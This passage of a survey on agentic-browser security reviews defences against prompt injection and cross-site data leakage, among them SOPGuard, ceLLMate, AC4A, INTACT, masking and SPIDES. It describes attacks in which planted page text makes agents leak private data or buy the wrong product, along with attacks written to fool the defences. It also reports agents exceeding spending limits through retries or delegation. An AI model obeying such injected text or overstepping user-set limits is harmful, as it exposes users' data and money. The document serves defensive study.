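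Chrome's first version of this design tracked only the read-writable set. That may partly explain why Roesner and Kohlbrenner, testing two months later, found that Chrome with Gemini met the preconditions for cross-origin theft. Berschadski wrote in *Future Mode Part 2* (August 2026) that Chrome limits the agent to origins strictly relevant to the task, but did not mention a separate read-only set. Neither post gives figures for how many attacks the gate stops or how often it blocks a page the user needed.

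### Why the same-origin policy misses the agent

The browser's same-origin policy already separates sites and needs no list. The browser labels every document, and every script running in it, with its origin. When a script tries to read data from another document, the browser compares their origins and blocks the access unless scheme, host and port all match. The http and https versions of a page therefore have different origins, as do a site's addresses with and without "www".

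The policy restricts scripts but not users. A user can deliberately move data between origins, for example by copying an order number from a shop into an email.

An agent can also move data between sites without a script. When it reads the bank's page with a browser tool, the text stays in its interaction history, the record that the model receives at every step. The agent can later type some of that text into another site. The browser doesn't block this because the second site's scripts never request the bank's data.

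*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, SOPBench, to measure how often this happens. It uses ten kinds of source page that hold private data, including bank, email and pharmacy pages, and five kinds of destination where a leak would matter: X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms. Nearly all the pages were synthetic, so no real user's data was at risk. In the main test, the agent first did an ordinary task on the source page, which brought private data into its history. It then did another ordinary task on the destination page, where an attacker had planted an instruction to disclose that data. A run counted as a violation only if the agent wrote exactly the data the attacker wanted.

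All five agentic browsers in the study failed often. ChatGPT Atlas, running GPT-5.5, leaked the data in 99 of its 150 runs. BrowserOS, an open-source browser, running GPT-5.4, leaked it in 81% to 100% of runs when the destination was Google Forms, depending on the source, but in only 3% to 42% when the destination was Reddit. Perhaps a request for personal details looks more natural in a form. When the researchers used another model to refine the attack text over repeated attempts, the range on Reddit rose to between 31% and 73%. Newer models resist prompt injection better, so current products may leak data less often.

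The agents also broke the policy without an attacker. In this test, the destination page contained a frame from the source site, and the user asked the agent to summarise the whole page and write the summary into a text box on it. BrowserOS copied the framed data every time. This case is narrow, however, as Wang and colleagues saw no violations when the agent visited the two pages one after the other with no planted instruction. Roesner and Kohlbrenner also point out that an attacker can exploit frames only if the sensitive site allows other sites to embed it.

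Another defence that works on any site is to scan each page for injected instructions. Wang and colleagues tried five such detectors, and none was reliable. WebSentinel missed at most 1% of the attacked pages but raised false alarms on 6% to 44% of the clean ones, depending on the destination. BrowseSafe missed 41% to 64% of the attacked pages.

### SOPGuard

Wang and colleagues' defence, SOPGuard, applies the same-origin policy to the agent. Whenever the agent reads a page, ordinary code stores the text in a database and labels it with the page's origin.

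The agent may then summarise, translate or calculate with what it has read, and the result should keep the labels of everything that went into it. After each response, SOPGuard therefore asks the model which pieces of new data the response contains and which stored items each one came from. The new item gets all their labels. If *x* comes from the items *d*₁ to *d*ₖ, its set of origins *O* is

*O*(*x*) = *O*(*d*₁) ∪ … ∪ *O*(*d*ₖ).

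An average of prices from two shops, for instance, carries both shops' labels. Text that comes only from the user's request carries none.

When the agent tries to type text into a page, SOPGuard's code compares the text's labels with the page's origin. If any label differs, SOPGuard pauses the action and shows a pop-up that names the origins and asks the user to approve or deny it. If the user approves, the transfer is no longer automatic but chosen by the user, and the same-origin policy has always allowed transfers that users choose.

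A stricter version could give every new item the labels of every page in the agent's history, without using the model's judgement. A malicious page couldn't evade this rule by misleading the model. But once the agent had visited a second site, the rule would trigger a warning for almost anything the agent typed from what it had read, even text from the current page. The model assigns labels much more precisely. In tests with two to ten origins, the predicted and correct label sets overlapped by at least 95.5% on average for GPT-5.4 and OpenAI o3, and by somewhat less for GPT-5.4-mini.

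Installing SOPGuard in BrowserOS reduced the violation rate to zero, with or without an attacker. Wang and colleagues then wrote attacks aimed at SOPGuard itself, in which the planted text was also meant to convince the model that the private data came from the current page. Manually written versions hardly raised the violation rate, and automatically refined ones raised it slightly but needed many more attempts. SOPGuard provides strong protection but can still be bypassed, because the model that assigns the labels also reads the attacker's text.

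SOPGuard had almost no effect on task completion. On Mind2Web, a benchmark of everyday web tasks, BrowserOS with GPT-5.4 scored 32.8% without it and 32.4% with it. The differences on two other general benchmarks were similarly small, and none of the three was statistically significant over five runs. But each Mind2Web task takes place on a single website, so that result mainly shows that SOPGuard rarely interferes when there is little to check. The researchers also wrote 100 harmless tasks involving pages from different origins, and the agent completed all of them with and without SOPGuard. Running time rose by 2.07% to 5.79%, and the extra model calls add to the cost. Neither the completion rate nor the running time shows how often a user would have to answer a pop-up.

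### Harmless transfers and harm within one site

That number depends on how often ordinary tasks move text between sites. Bloomberg's *Google Chrome's AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026) reports that one of Google's main examples for auto browse is planning a family trip by comparing prices on airline and hotel websites. Reading the prices and reporting them to the user would not trigger SOPGuard, because the agent writes nothing into a page. Typing travel dates that the user supplied would not trigger it either. But if the agent finds the cheapest flight and then types its dates into a hotel's search box, the dates carry the airline's label and the user gets a pop-up.

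An agent shopping for the coffee maker also moves data across origins when it types the name of a model it found on Amazon into another shop's search box, or copies the user's home address from Amazon into an unknown shop's form. SOPGuard shows the user the same prompt in both cases, although only the address is private. A person who has approved ten product names may well approve the address without reading the pop-up. Agent Origin Sets would interrupt the user less, since Chrome could accept both shops as relevant at the start, but then they wouldn't stop the agent from sending the address either.

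Origins also correspond poorly to companies. A shop may run its catalogue on one host and its checkout on another, so SOPGuard would treat a product code copied between them as a transfer to an outside party. On a social network, the user's private messages, their public profile and every stranger's posts can all share one origin. In one test case in *SPIDES* (2026), a direct message contains an instruction for the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into their public profile on the same network. A check on origins allows this because the labels match.

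Many of the worst mistakes don't involve copying text. SOPGuard's check runs when the agent types, but an agent can delete an account, accept a warranty or place an order with a single click. Chrome's other safeguards include asking the user before a purchase, but Chrome must first detect that the next click is a purchase.

### What the browser knows about each element

The browser has more information about a button than its position. In *What It Is, Not What It Says*, Iqbal (2026) argues that an agent can determine, without help from the site's operator, who put each element on a page and what the browser will let that element do. A link can open a page and a form can send its fields, but a plain paragraph can do neither, whatever its text says.

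Iqbal identifies who put an element on a page by running a script in the browser before the page's own scripts start. This script records which script creates or changes each element. Browsers normally treat everything in a site's main document as the site's own, even if an advertiser's script wrote it. On 1,270 live home pages, this attribution missed 58.7% of the elements that outside companies had created or changed. Agent Origin Sets has the same gap. Chrome can hide an advertiser's frame from the model, but it can't hide an advertisement that a script writes directly into a shop's page, because that advertisement has the shop's origin.

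A set of 76 fixed rules assigns each element possible interactions and effects based on its HTML type and attributes, and 14 more rules adjust these interactions and effects for the element's surroundings. For example, text inside a link can be clicked, but a disabled button can't. The effects include changing the page, opening another page and sending a request. Iqbal calls the resulting record of the page GENTREE.

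INTACT, the agent built on this record, shows the model one element at a time, along with the user's request and a bare list of the actions chosen so far. The model decides whether the task needs that element. Code then permits only an action that the element supports, and asks the user before acting on anything from an outside company. If a malicious note tells the agent to click "Buy now", the model sees the note only while deciding what to do with the note itself, and the note can't be clicked.

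Iqbal compared INTACT with a planner that reads the whole page at once, on 1,091 real pages, each containing one planted attack. The model was instructed to obey injected text, so the test measured how well INTACT contains a model that an attacker has already persuaded.

| | Whole page at once | INTACT |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that got a step into the plan | 73.1% | 12.8% |
| Harmless plans judged suitable for the task | 59.3% | 56.2% |
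| Harmless plans judged unsuitable | 4.9% | 10.0% |
| Median planning time | 2.5 seconds | 83.2 seconds |
| Median planning cost | 0.21 cents | 0.45 cents |

The attacks that got through INTACT could at most produce a request for the user's consent. Most were the attacker's own buttons labelled "Continue", which look like an ordinary next step when the model sees them in isolation. There were also few interruptions, with no questions in 979 of the 1,091 harmless tasks. More than half of the remaining 112 involved a cookie dialog from an outside company.

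The loss of usefulness is harder to judge, because neither planner carried out its plans. A model rated the plans instead, and its verdict was uncertain for roughly a third of them. It rated only the whole-page plan as suitable on 3.7% of the tasks. INTACT's planner also can't compare values in different elements, so it would struggle to choose the cheapest of twenty coffee makers. Iqbal estimates that running the model calls in parallel would cut the median planning time to 12.5 seconds.

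INTACT also treats everything the site itself delivers as trusted. A shop normally serves its customers' reviews from its own servers, so the record would show a malicious review as the shop's own content. Reading elements separately would still keep the review's text from directing a click elsewhere on the page, but if the review contained a link, the agent could follow it without asking.

GENTREE can establish that Amazon's own page contains a button and that clicking it may send a request, but not whether the request searches for a coffee maker or buys one. Iqbal explicitly leaves that judgement to a separate layer. The record marks whether an effect can be undone, but its categories are too broad to single out a purchase. Sending a request always counts as irreversible, while submitting a form or opening a page counts as undetermined. In INTACT's plans for harmless tasks, about 48% of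 the steps had an irreversible external effect by this definition. Another 45% were undetermined, including steps that only read text. A rule that the agent must ask the user before every irreversible step would therefore interrupt about half the steps in these plans, and it still couldn't express a $50 limit.

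## Rules written for each website's requests and data

Someone who knows Amazon's website can specify once which browser request places an order. Ordinary code can then enforce the $50 limit on the coffee maker, regardless of what the agent's model outputs. ceLLMate, the browser extension by Meng and colleagues, works this way. AC4A, a permission system from the University of Washington, applies a similar idea to the data on a page.

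### Naming a site's requests

When a click changes something on a website, the browser normally sends the site's server an HTTP request, the kind of message that fetches a page or submits data. ceLLMate avoids the semantic gap by restricting HTTP requests instead of clicks. For example, the browser has to send an order as a request no matter how the agent reached the checkout.

A request has a method (usually GET to fetch something and POST to submit something), an address and sometimes a body of data. An agent sitemap is a file that gives names to all of a site's security-relevant requests. Three entries from the example for Amazon look like this, with an asterisk for any text:

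| Method | Address on Amazon's site | Named action |
|---|---|---|
| GET | `/gp/cart/view.html*` | ViewCart |
| POST | `/cart*` | UpdateCart |
| POST | `/checkout/p/*/spc/place-order*` | PlaceOrder |

Each entry also has a plain-language description. It may list values that a rule will need and where to find them. Amazon's order request doesn't contain the total, so the PlaceOrder entry lists that one value and points to the line of the checkout page that shows it.

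The site's developers, or a third party whom users trust, then write policies for the named actions. A policy allows an action, denies it, or allows it on a condition. For example, one policy for Amazon allows ViewCart, and another allows PlaceOrder if the total does not exceed a maximum, which the policy leaves blank.

A company's administrators can write policies and install them in every employee's browser, and expert users can write and install their own. For everyone else, a model selects from the existing policies.

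### Choosing rules for a task

Suppose the user types "buy a coffee maker on Amazon if the total is under $50". The model first lists the websites the request names as places to do the task, here only Amazon. It then receives Amazon's policies with their descriptions and returns the smallest set that is enough for the task. This set would permit changing the cart, viewing it, and placing an order with a maximum total of $50. A policy for changing the delivery address would stay off.

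The model sees only the user's request and the policies, so a malicious product review can't influence its choice.

The policies on each site must form a partial order for "smallest" to have a definite meaning. One policy ranks below another if the actions it allows are a subset of the other's. If both "view the cart" and "view and edit the cart" would be enough, the model should pick the first. If two policies overlapped but neither contained the other, it would be unclear which was smaller.

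The extension then shows the user the selected policies, their descriptions and the $50 figure. The user can adjust them before confirming, and afterwards they stay fixed unless the user changes them. The extension therefore interrupts the user once per task, however many clicks the task takes.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) criticises existing systems for turning ordinary language into policies with an unvalidated model call, which doesn't guarantee that the policy is correct. It would presumably criticise ceLLMate in the same way, but selecting policies from a list leaves the model far less room for error than writing rules from scratch, and the user can check a short list. Selecting is also less flexible, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes about pre-approved templates in general. A user can't use a ready-made policy to forbid extended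 warranties, for example, unless somebody has written one.

### Enforcing the $50 limit

Once the user confirms the policies, the extension converts them into a table that specifies whether to allow each request pattern, deny it, or run a function. When the agent clicks the order button, the extension intercepts the request, recognises it as PlaceOrder and runs the function that checks the price limit. The extension allows a $42 order but blocks a $58 one, even if an injected instruction has made the model treat the more expensive machine as the user's choice.

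The example policy also allows an order for exactly $50, although the user said "under $50". The difference is minor here, but it shows that the closest available policy may not exactly match the request.

The extension needs an up-to-date order total. The total appears only on the checkout page, which the browser discards before sending the order request, so the extension runs a small script on that page to watch the total and keeps the latest value. If the agent raises the quantity from one to two and clicks the order button before the page updates, the extension still has $42 on record and approves an order that costs $84. Amazon prevents this by disabling the button until the new total appears. For sites that don't, Meng and colleagues add a proxy that slows the agent down when it makes changes in quick succession. They call this an interim approach because a general solution needs the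 website's cooperation.

The price rule also checks each order separately. An agent could place two orders of $49 and spend $98 without breaking it, and nothing in the rule would stop a third. ceLLMate can therefore count matching requests and pass the count to the policy. If *t* is the current total and *n* is the number of orders already sent, the rule becomes:

allow PlaceOrder only if *t* ≤ 50 and *n* < 1.

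The counter is optional, so a user or administrator has to remember to set it. It also counts requests rather than purchases, so if the shop declines the card, the agent has presumably used up its one order without buying anything.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes two other ways to exceed a limit of one purchase. After a timeout, an agent may repeat an order that had gone through. It may also give the task to two other agents that are each allowed to buy one item, and both may buy one. ceLLMate's counter should stop the repeated order, but it is stored in one browser's extension, so it wouldn't stop a second agent in another browser. Zhou and Zhang suggest a shared record in which an agent reserves a purchase before making it. The system must check the remaining allowance and reserve the purchase in one indivisible step, so that two agents can't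 both use the last remaining purchase. An order whose outcome is unknown should stay on the record until the shop confirms what happened.

### Tests of ceLLMate

Meng and colleagues tested how well models select policies on 209 tasks adapted from WebBench, a collection of tasks for web agents. The original tasks were often too vague. In one, the agent had to put a striped top from Shein in the cart and note the final price. In the rewritten version, the agent had to find an exact top in a given size and check out if the total was under $50. Two researchers labelled each task with the smallest sufficient set of policies. The last column covers the retail tasks that also required the model to fill in values such as a maximum price.

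| Model | Retail (149 tasks) | Travel (36) | Version control (24) | Retail, policies and values (32) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.6% | 94.4% | 95.8% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.3% | 97.2% | 100% | 81.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.3% | 100% | 95.8% | 96.9% |

Selection alone was above 94% in every category, but the last column is more relevant to a spending limit. Models often left out values that the request only implied. When asked to add a Dyson hair dryer to the cart and then change the quantity to three, they tended to omit the quantity for the first step. With only 32 tasks, each error lowers a model's score by about three percentage points, so the differences between models are imprecise. Newer models probably do better, but real users don't rewrite their requests to suit the test.

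Models sometimes selected too few permissions and sometimes too many. When asked to create a board on Shein and rename it, a model omitted the permission to rename, which would have blocked half the task. In other cases, such as creating a repository on GitHub, a model could select more permissions than the task needed. The user will notice a missing permission when the agent gets stuck, but an extra one causes no trouble until somebody exploits it, and the user's only chance to catch it before then is on the confirmation screen.

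The researchers then tested enforcement on GitLab, using WASP, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks on web agents. WASP's two user tasks for GitLab are to comment on an issue that "we are working on it" and to upvote an issue. The model selected the right policies for both. WASP's attack texts rarely fool current models, so the researchers replaced the agent with 12 scripts that pursued the attackers' goals directly. ceLLMate blocked all 12 scripts, which tried, for example, to delete a project, steal access tokens and register the attacker's own login key.

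This is good evidence that the limits hold even when an attacker fully controls the agent. But it covers only two tasks on one website, and every attack needed an action that the active policies did not allow. The case study therefore can't show what happens when the attacker uses the permission to comment. It also gives no task completion rate, because scripts replaced the agent. A legitimate task could fail if the policies blocked a background request that GitLab needed, and this test wouldn't detect it.

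*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) fills part of that gap. Its system, COBRA, includes a modified version of ceLLMate's proxy and uses ceLLMate's sitemaps for GitLab and Reddit. Without the sitemaps, COBRA could only restrict the agent to certain hosts. That stopped the five WASP attacks that led to another site, but all 14 attacks that stayed on the same site succeeded. With the sitemaps, all 19 attacks failed, and the agent still completed all the legitimate tasks.

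ceLLMate also slows browsing a little. A sequence of 11 page visits on GitLab took 13.93 seconds without it. With 100 sitemap entries the sequence took 7.25% longer, and with 300 entries 15% longer, or about two seconds. An agent usually spends much more time than that waiting for its model.

### Hiding data the agent doesn't need

ceLLMate can block the request for a page, but if it lets the page through, the agent can read everything on it. An agent that needs to find a free afternoon in June may also see a medical appointment in July. Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, address this by restricting the data and controls an agent can reach within a page.

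In AC4A, each application arranges its resources in a tree. A calendar might have years at the top, then months, then days. A permission combines an action with part of the tree, such as reading `Year(2026)::Month(June)`. It also covers everything below that part, so this permission includes every day in June 2026. A question mark stands for any value, so `Year(?)::Month(January)` means January of every year.

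To decide whether the agent may do something, AC4A subtracts what the user has granted from what the agent needs. The application supplies a function *D*(*r*, *h*), which returns the part of a needed resource *r* that a granted permission *h* does not cover. AC4A starts with the full set of needs, *R*₀, and goes through the granted permissions *h*₁ to *h*ₖ for the same action:

*R*ᵢ = the union of *D*(*r*, *h*ᵢ) over every *r* in *R*ᵢ₋₁.

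AC4A allows an action only if nothing is left after subtracting the agent's permissions from what the action needs. Suppose the agent wants to read June and July 2026 but has permission only for June. Subtracting June leaves July, so AC4A refuses and shows the user that permission for July is missing. Permission to read July wouldn't let the agent create an event there, because AC4A checks each type of action separately. The developer can safely write a subtraction function that sometimes reports too much as uncovered, since the result is only the annoyance of AC4A blocking something the user allowed. A function that reports too little would give the agent access it shouldn't have.

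For web pages, a configuration file links page elements to resources and actions. The example for Outlook's calendar lists the grid of events (read), the "New event" button (create) and the "Save" button (write). It also specifies how AC4A uses the page's text to work out which month the grid shows. Before the agent sees the page, AC4A places a dark box marked with an X over every listed element for which the agent lacks permission. It repeats the check whenever the page or the permissions change.

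Sharma and Grossman demonstrate this with a flight booking. In Outlook, an agent with permission to read June 2026 could see that month, but July and the "Save" button remained covered. On Expedia, permission to read flights uncovered the flight search but not a pop-up for car hire. Booking flight DL 1847 needed a separate permission for that flight, and reading the user's card details needed another. Users would soon tire of granting so many separate permissions. A model can propose the missing permissions for the user to approve or, in a mode the paper calls YOLO, grant them without asking. Sharma and Grossman say this mode provides no security beyond a log.

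reSHARMA's code repository for *AC4A* lists more than 100 test scenarios as demonstrations but gives no success rates, so how much the rules reduce task completion is unknown.

When AC4A covers a button, the agent might still be able to perform the same action through a keyboard shortcut or a second button that nobody has listed. ceLLMate would catch the resulting request. AC4A also has no conditions on amounts, so a developer would have to create a separate resource to allow a checkout below $200. In the coffee maker example, a browser could in principle use AC4A to hide the order history and ceLLMate to enforce the price limit, but someone would then have to write two descriptions of every shop.

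### Labour and upkeep

Meng and colleagues mapped 51 GitLab project operations by hand. This was easier because GitLab is open source and its code includes a list of routes that matches each address to the code that handles it. They compare the effort to writing documentation for programmers, which most developers have done. If a website's code isn't public, someone outside the company would have to observe its requests instead, and could easily miss some.

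AC4A makes it easier for outsiders to write rules for a website. Sharma and Grossman wrote a working file for Outlook without Microsoft's help or access to its servers. But the file lists only three elements in one view, and protecting the whole calendar would mean covering the other views too. A developer who wants the full system must also define the resource tree, the actions and the subtraction function.

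If a shop moves or relabels its order button, the request the button sends usually stays the same, so ceLLMate's sitemap doesn't need to change. The sitemap needs an update when the shop changes its URLs, their parameters or what the server does with them.

The total is more fragile because ceLLMate reads it from the page. The Amazon sitemap identifies it as the fourth line of the order summary. If Amazon added a line for gift wrapping above it, the fourth line might show a smaller sum, and the $50 check would approve the order using the wrong number. Meng and colleagues recommend that developers give the total a permanent label so that the sitemap still identifies it if it moves.

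AC4A relies entirely on page elements. Its Outlook file identifies the calendar grid by the class name `ZlutZ`, which looks machine-generated and could change in a routine update. If it did, the agent would see the whole calendar, because AC4A leaves any element it doesn't recognise visible, and the user would get no warning. Sharma and Grossman consider the work of writing and maintaining these files AC4A's most significant practical limitation.

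An outdated rule can therefore be worse than an outdated skill. An agent tends to fail at its task when a learned skill no longer matches the site, but a rule that no longer matches may let it do something the user had forbidden.

Zhou and Zhang give a condition that every such system has to meet. Let *P* be the policy the user approved and *M*(*P*) the rules that implement it. *E*(*M*(*P*)) is everything those rules let through, and *α* translates these effects into the policy's own terms. Then

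*α*(*E*(*M*(*P*))) ⊆ ⟦*P*⟧,

where ⟦*P*⟧ is the set of effects the policy allows. Suppose a shop introduces a "Buy now" button that sends orders to a new address, and the sitemap doesn't list it. An $80 order could then get through, which violates the condition even though the code that compares prices contains no mistake.

COBRA reduces one of these risks by storing a digital fingerprint of each sitemap the user approves and asking for approval again if the file changes at all, even in a description. This prevents silent changes to the rules, but users are interrupted more often and have to judge a technical document. The fingerprint also detects only changes to the sitemap, so it still matches if the shop changes and nobody updates the file.

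### Sites without a map

Hardly any websites publish an agent sitemap, and Iqbal doubts that many will. Websites have been slow to adopt even established protections such as Content Security Policy, which lets a site specify which scripts browsers should trust. Iqbal also notes that third-party scripts create parts of a page while it loads, so nobody can label the whole page in advance. This objection is stronger against AC4A than against ceLLMate, because a website still decides which requests its own server accepts.

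Meng and colleagues reply that developers already know their site's requests and want to protect their users. They also argue that sitemaps are more realistic than having every site offer special functions for agents, because most websites took about two decades to adopt TLS, the encryption behind https. But that history suggests that sitemaps might also spread slowly. Their better argument is that a site doesn't have to take part. Volunteers maintain EasyList, the list of advertisements that many ad blockers use, and a similar group could maintain sitemaps for popular shops, though a small regional shop would probably still have none.

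AC4A leaves a page fully visible if no map exists for it. Without a map, COBRA still limits the agent to permitted hosts, but all 14 same-site attacks on WASP succeeded with only that limit in place. Meng and colleagues write that ceLLMate falls back to the status quo wherever a sitemap is incomplete or wrong, although it still blocks sites the task doesn't need.

Zingrillo and colleagues built MESA, a tool that drafts sitemaps by crawling a website, recording its pages and forms, and having a model propose a list of operations. Without human corrections, the sitemaps contained every operation needed for 18 of 25 tasks on various websites and for 18 of 26 tasks on a copy of Reddit. Of the 18 tasks on various websites, COBRA had completed 11 with host limits alone, and it completed 10 of those 11 with the generated sitemaps. The loss was small, but 11 tasks are too few to estimate it well.

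These results show whether a draft sitemap includes what legitimate tasks need, but not whether it includes every dangerous operation. This matters less for COBRA, because once a site has an approved sitemap, COBRA rejects any request that the plan didn't select from it, so a gap in the sitemap blocks the agent. With ceLLMate's fallback, a gap leaves an operation unprotected, so a generated sitemap would need a much more careful review.

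### Misuse of permitted actions

The $50 rule doesn't check what is in the cart. An attacker's review could persuade the agent to buy a different product for $49, and the order would satisfy both the price limit and the counter. On GitLab, an agent with permission to comment can write anything in a comment, including private information.

Meng and colleagues describe this as a basic trade-off in any system that limits permissions, and suggest narrower policies, checks by the website or other defences alongside ceLLMate. WASP includes two such attacks, in which only the text of a permitted message was harmful, and Zingrillo and colleagues report that sitemaps couldn't help against them. Tracking what influenced a request could stop some of these attacks, but ceLLMate leaves that tracking to other systems.

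Narrower permissions would help when the user knows the details of the task in advance. In *PAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues contrast permission to make transfers with permission to transfer $100 to Bob, which is all that a request to send him $100 implies. A shopper who lets the agent choose a coffee maker can't give such specific permission.

A related problem with AC4A is that permissions last until the user removes them. If a user lets the agent change one meeting, it could later use the same permission to delete another event on that day. Sharma and Grossman say that single-use permissions would reduce the risk, but somebody would have to decide when each one expires.

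### Traffic the rules can't read

Some websites send updates through WebSockets, which are connections that stay open and carry messages in any format, including private or binary ones. A message may contain only a small change to a document, so a general tool can't easily tell a corrected spelling from a deleted page. Meng and colleagues leave WebSocket messages to future work and argue that harmful actions such as purchases mostly travel as ordinary HTTP requests. That is plausible for shops, but an online document editor may send its most important changes through a WebSocket.

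### Vague requests

ceLLMate needs the user to name the website and describe the task clearly. It accepts "purchase a coffee maker on Amazon" but rejects "purchase a coffee maker", because the shorter request doesn't say which sites the agent may use. It also grants nothing for a request such as "follow the commands on website.com". The models mostly respected this rule. When a request named no site, they correctly returned an empty list at least 96% of the time, although a request about a Sony television sometimes led them to add Sony's website.

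Meng and colleagues reply that even a human security expert would struggle to write a good policy for such a request, and that refusing access makes the agent less useful but gives an attacker nothing. But people often give an agent a task because they don't know which website they need. The user could let an agent search a dozen unfamiliar shops for the cheapest coffee maker, but they would have to choose a shop first for ceLLMate to enforce the $50 limit.

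## Keeping untrusted page content from steering the agent

ceLLMate's $50 limit doesn't stop a malicious review from steering the agent to a different coffee maker. To prevent this, a system has to control which parts of a page reach the model that chooses the actions, or keep track of what that model has read.

Both methods depend on separating trusted from untrusted content. On a product page, the shop supplies the menus, prices and order button, but it can't vouch for reviews or advertisements. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that Simon Willison proposed in 2023. A planning model chooses the actions but never reads untrusted content, while a quarantined model reads that content but cannot act.

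Keeping untrusted content from steering an agent is fairly easy when the agent calls named functions, because an email, for example, arrives as data, separate from the description of the function that fetched it. It is harder for a web agent, because the page it has to read to find an order button also contains untrusted text such as customer reviews.

### Hiding untrusted text behind placeholders

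*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev et al., 2026) hides the untrusted parts of a page before the agent sees the page. The site operator marks every element that contains untrusted content, and a script in the browser covers each one with a placeholder such as "merchant-name:3". The script also masks marked elements that the page adds later.

With masking, the agent still sees the layout, the official product details and the buttons, and it chooses each step after looking at the current page. Masking is therefore a natural comparison for Baya, an agent in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) that commits to its steps in advance.

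When the agent needs information from a hidden element, it sends the quarantined model the element's identifier, a question and the type of answer required, chosen from five available types.

| Type of answer | What the agent must specify | A possible question about a review |
|---|---|---|
| True or false | Nothing more | Does the reviewer mention a leak? |
| Whole number | Lowest and highest value | How many months did the machine last? |
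| Decimal number | Lowest and highest value | How many litres does the tank hold? |
| Date | Nothing more | When did the reviewer buy it? |
| Fixed choice | Up to ten options | Is the review positive, neutral or negative? |

Ordinary code checks that the answer fits the type and passes it to the agent without the quarantined model's reasoning. An instruction such as "go to this address and log in again" fits none of the five types, so the code blocks it. This holds however persuasive the instruction is, because the system is designed to work even if an attacker fully controls any model that reads the hidden text.

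### Tests of masking

Nikolić and colleagues built ten test websites, including a bank, a shop, a forum and a job board, and wrote ten tasks for each. Half of the tasks needed only trusted content, such as filtering a shop's products by size. The other half required hidden information, such as the number of votes for a forum post. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 completed about as many tasks with masking as without it. Masking multiplied the median cost per task by 1.05 to 1.84, depending on the model and the kind of task. About 15% of tasks became cheaper, which the researchers attribute to less clutter on the page.

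They also tested masking on GitLab, with 41 kinds of task from WebArena. The agents solved most of them, but failed when the answer was free text, such as the name of the person who had contributed most to a project. The researchers added a fallback for these cases, in which the agent declares the task unsolvable and the quarantined model may then return text if the user approves it. The user sees the question, the original content and the proposed answer, and can edit or reject the answer. With this fallback the agents completed as many tasks as without masking, but the user had to make sure that no injected instruction got through.

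The researchers tested security by running strengthened versions of WASP's GitLab attacks against Claude Sonnet 4. The attacks succeeded 17% of the time with no defence, 8% with a warning in the agent's instructions, and never with masking. When the researchers left only the issue description containing the attack unmasked, the success rate rose to 6%, so mislabelling that one element removed most of masking's advantage over the warning.

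### False answers of the right type

An attacker who can't give the agent instructions may still control the answers it receives. In one of Nikolić and colleagues' examples, the user asks the agent to invite Marko to the "dotfiles" project on GitLab. The agent can't see the project names, so it asks a quarantined model whether each project is "dotfiles" and acts on the first yes. If the name of an attacker's project misleads the quarantined model, the agent invites Marko to the wrong project. The researchers suggest asking about all the candidates at once and treating more than one yes as a sign of tampering.

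Corrupting an overall impression drawn from many reviews is harder. The quarantined model reads each review separately, without access to the others, so a malicious review can falsify only the answer about that review.

*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) argues that a single bit can be enough to steer an agent. For example, if the agent will buy a coffee maker unless a certain review mentions a leak, whoever controls that true-or-false answer controls the purchase. Masking restricts the form of the answer but not what the agent may do after receiving it.

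### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control labels data with its source and keeps the labels attached as the data moves through the system. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* contrasts it with access control, which only decides whether an agent may use a resource. SOPGuard uses only origins as labels and asks the user only before text crosses from one origin to another.

SPIDES, from a team that includes one of the two lead researchers behind masking, gives each page element two labels. The integrity label *I* is either Trusted or Untrusted. The reader set *R* lists who may receive the content: the user and any number of web origins. Public content has everyone in its reader set. In a shop, the labels might look like this:

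| Element | Integrity | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the coffee maker | Trusted | Public |
| Customer review | Untrusted | Public |
| Saved card number | Trusted | The user and the shop |

The site operator writes these labels into the page's HTML, and an element without its own label inherits that of the nearest labelled element enclosing it. The user keeps a list of sites whose operators they trust. SPIDES ignores labels on other sites and treats everything there as Untrusted and Public.

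The agent's context, meaning everything the planning model has read so far, has a label too. It starts as Trusted and Public. SPIDES replaces an element with a variable such as `[var_2]` if showing it would make the context's label stricter, which is the case when

(*I*_ctx = Trusted and *I* = Untrusted) or *R*_ctx ⊈ *R*.

At the start of a task, this condition hides both the review and the card number from the agent. The agent can type a hidden variable's value into a form without seeing it, or pass the variable to a quarantined model. Unlike in masking, the quarantined model may answer in free text, because its answer becomes another hidden variable with the labels of whatever the model read.

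Sometimes the agent has to know a value to decide what to do next. It can then reveal the variable, and the context takes on its labels. If the variable is Untrusted, *I*_ctx becomes Untrusted. The readers shrink to those that both sets allow:

*R*_ctx ← *R*_ctx ∩ *R*.

The context's label can only become stricter during a task.

### Trusted action and permitted flow

SPIDES uses two conditions to decide whether an action can go ahead without approval.

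- Trusted action, *P*_T, holds if *I*_ctx = Trusted and every variable in the action's input is Trusted.
- Permitted flow, *P*_F, holds if *o* ∈ *R*_ctx ∩ *R*_arg. Here *o* is the origin that would receive the data, and *R*_arg is the intersection of the reader sets of all variables in the input.

The required condition depends on the action and the site.

| Action | Condition |
|---|---|
| Reading the page | None |
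| Clicking, opening an address or submitting a form on a trusted site | *P*_T |
| The same actions on any other site | *P*_T or *P*_F |
| Typing or selecting an option without submitting, on any site | *P*_T or *P*_F |
| Running code in the page | Always blocked |

SPIDES treats every click on a trusted site as one that might place an order, so it doesn't have to identify the button that does. This avoids the semantic gap without a map of the site's requests, but harmless clicks have to meet the same condition as purchases.

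Suppose the user wants a coffee maker that doesn't leak and costs under $50, from a shop on the trusted list. The agent has the quarantined model read the reviews, and its answer becomes a hidden variable labelled Untrusted. To choose a machine, the agent has to reveal that answer, which makes the context Untrusted. *P*_T then fails for the click on "Place order", so the user has to approve it. SPIDES can't distinguish honest reviews from planted ones, so it requests approval either way.

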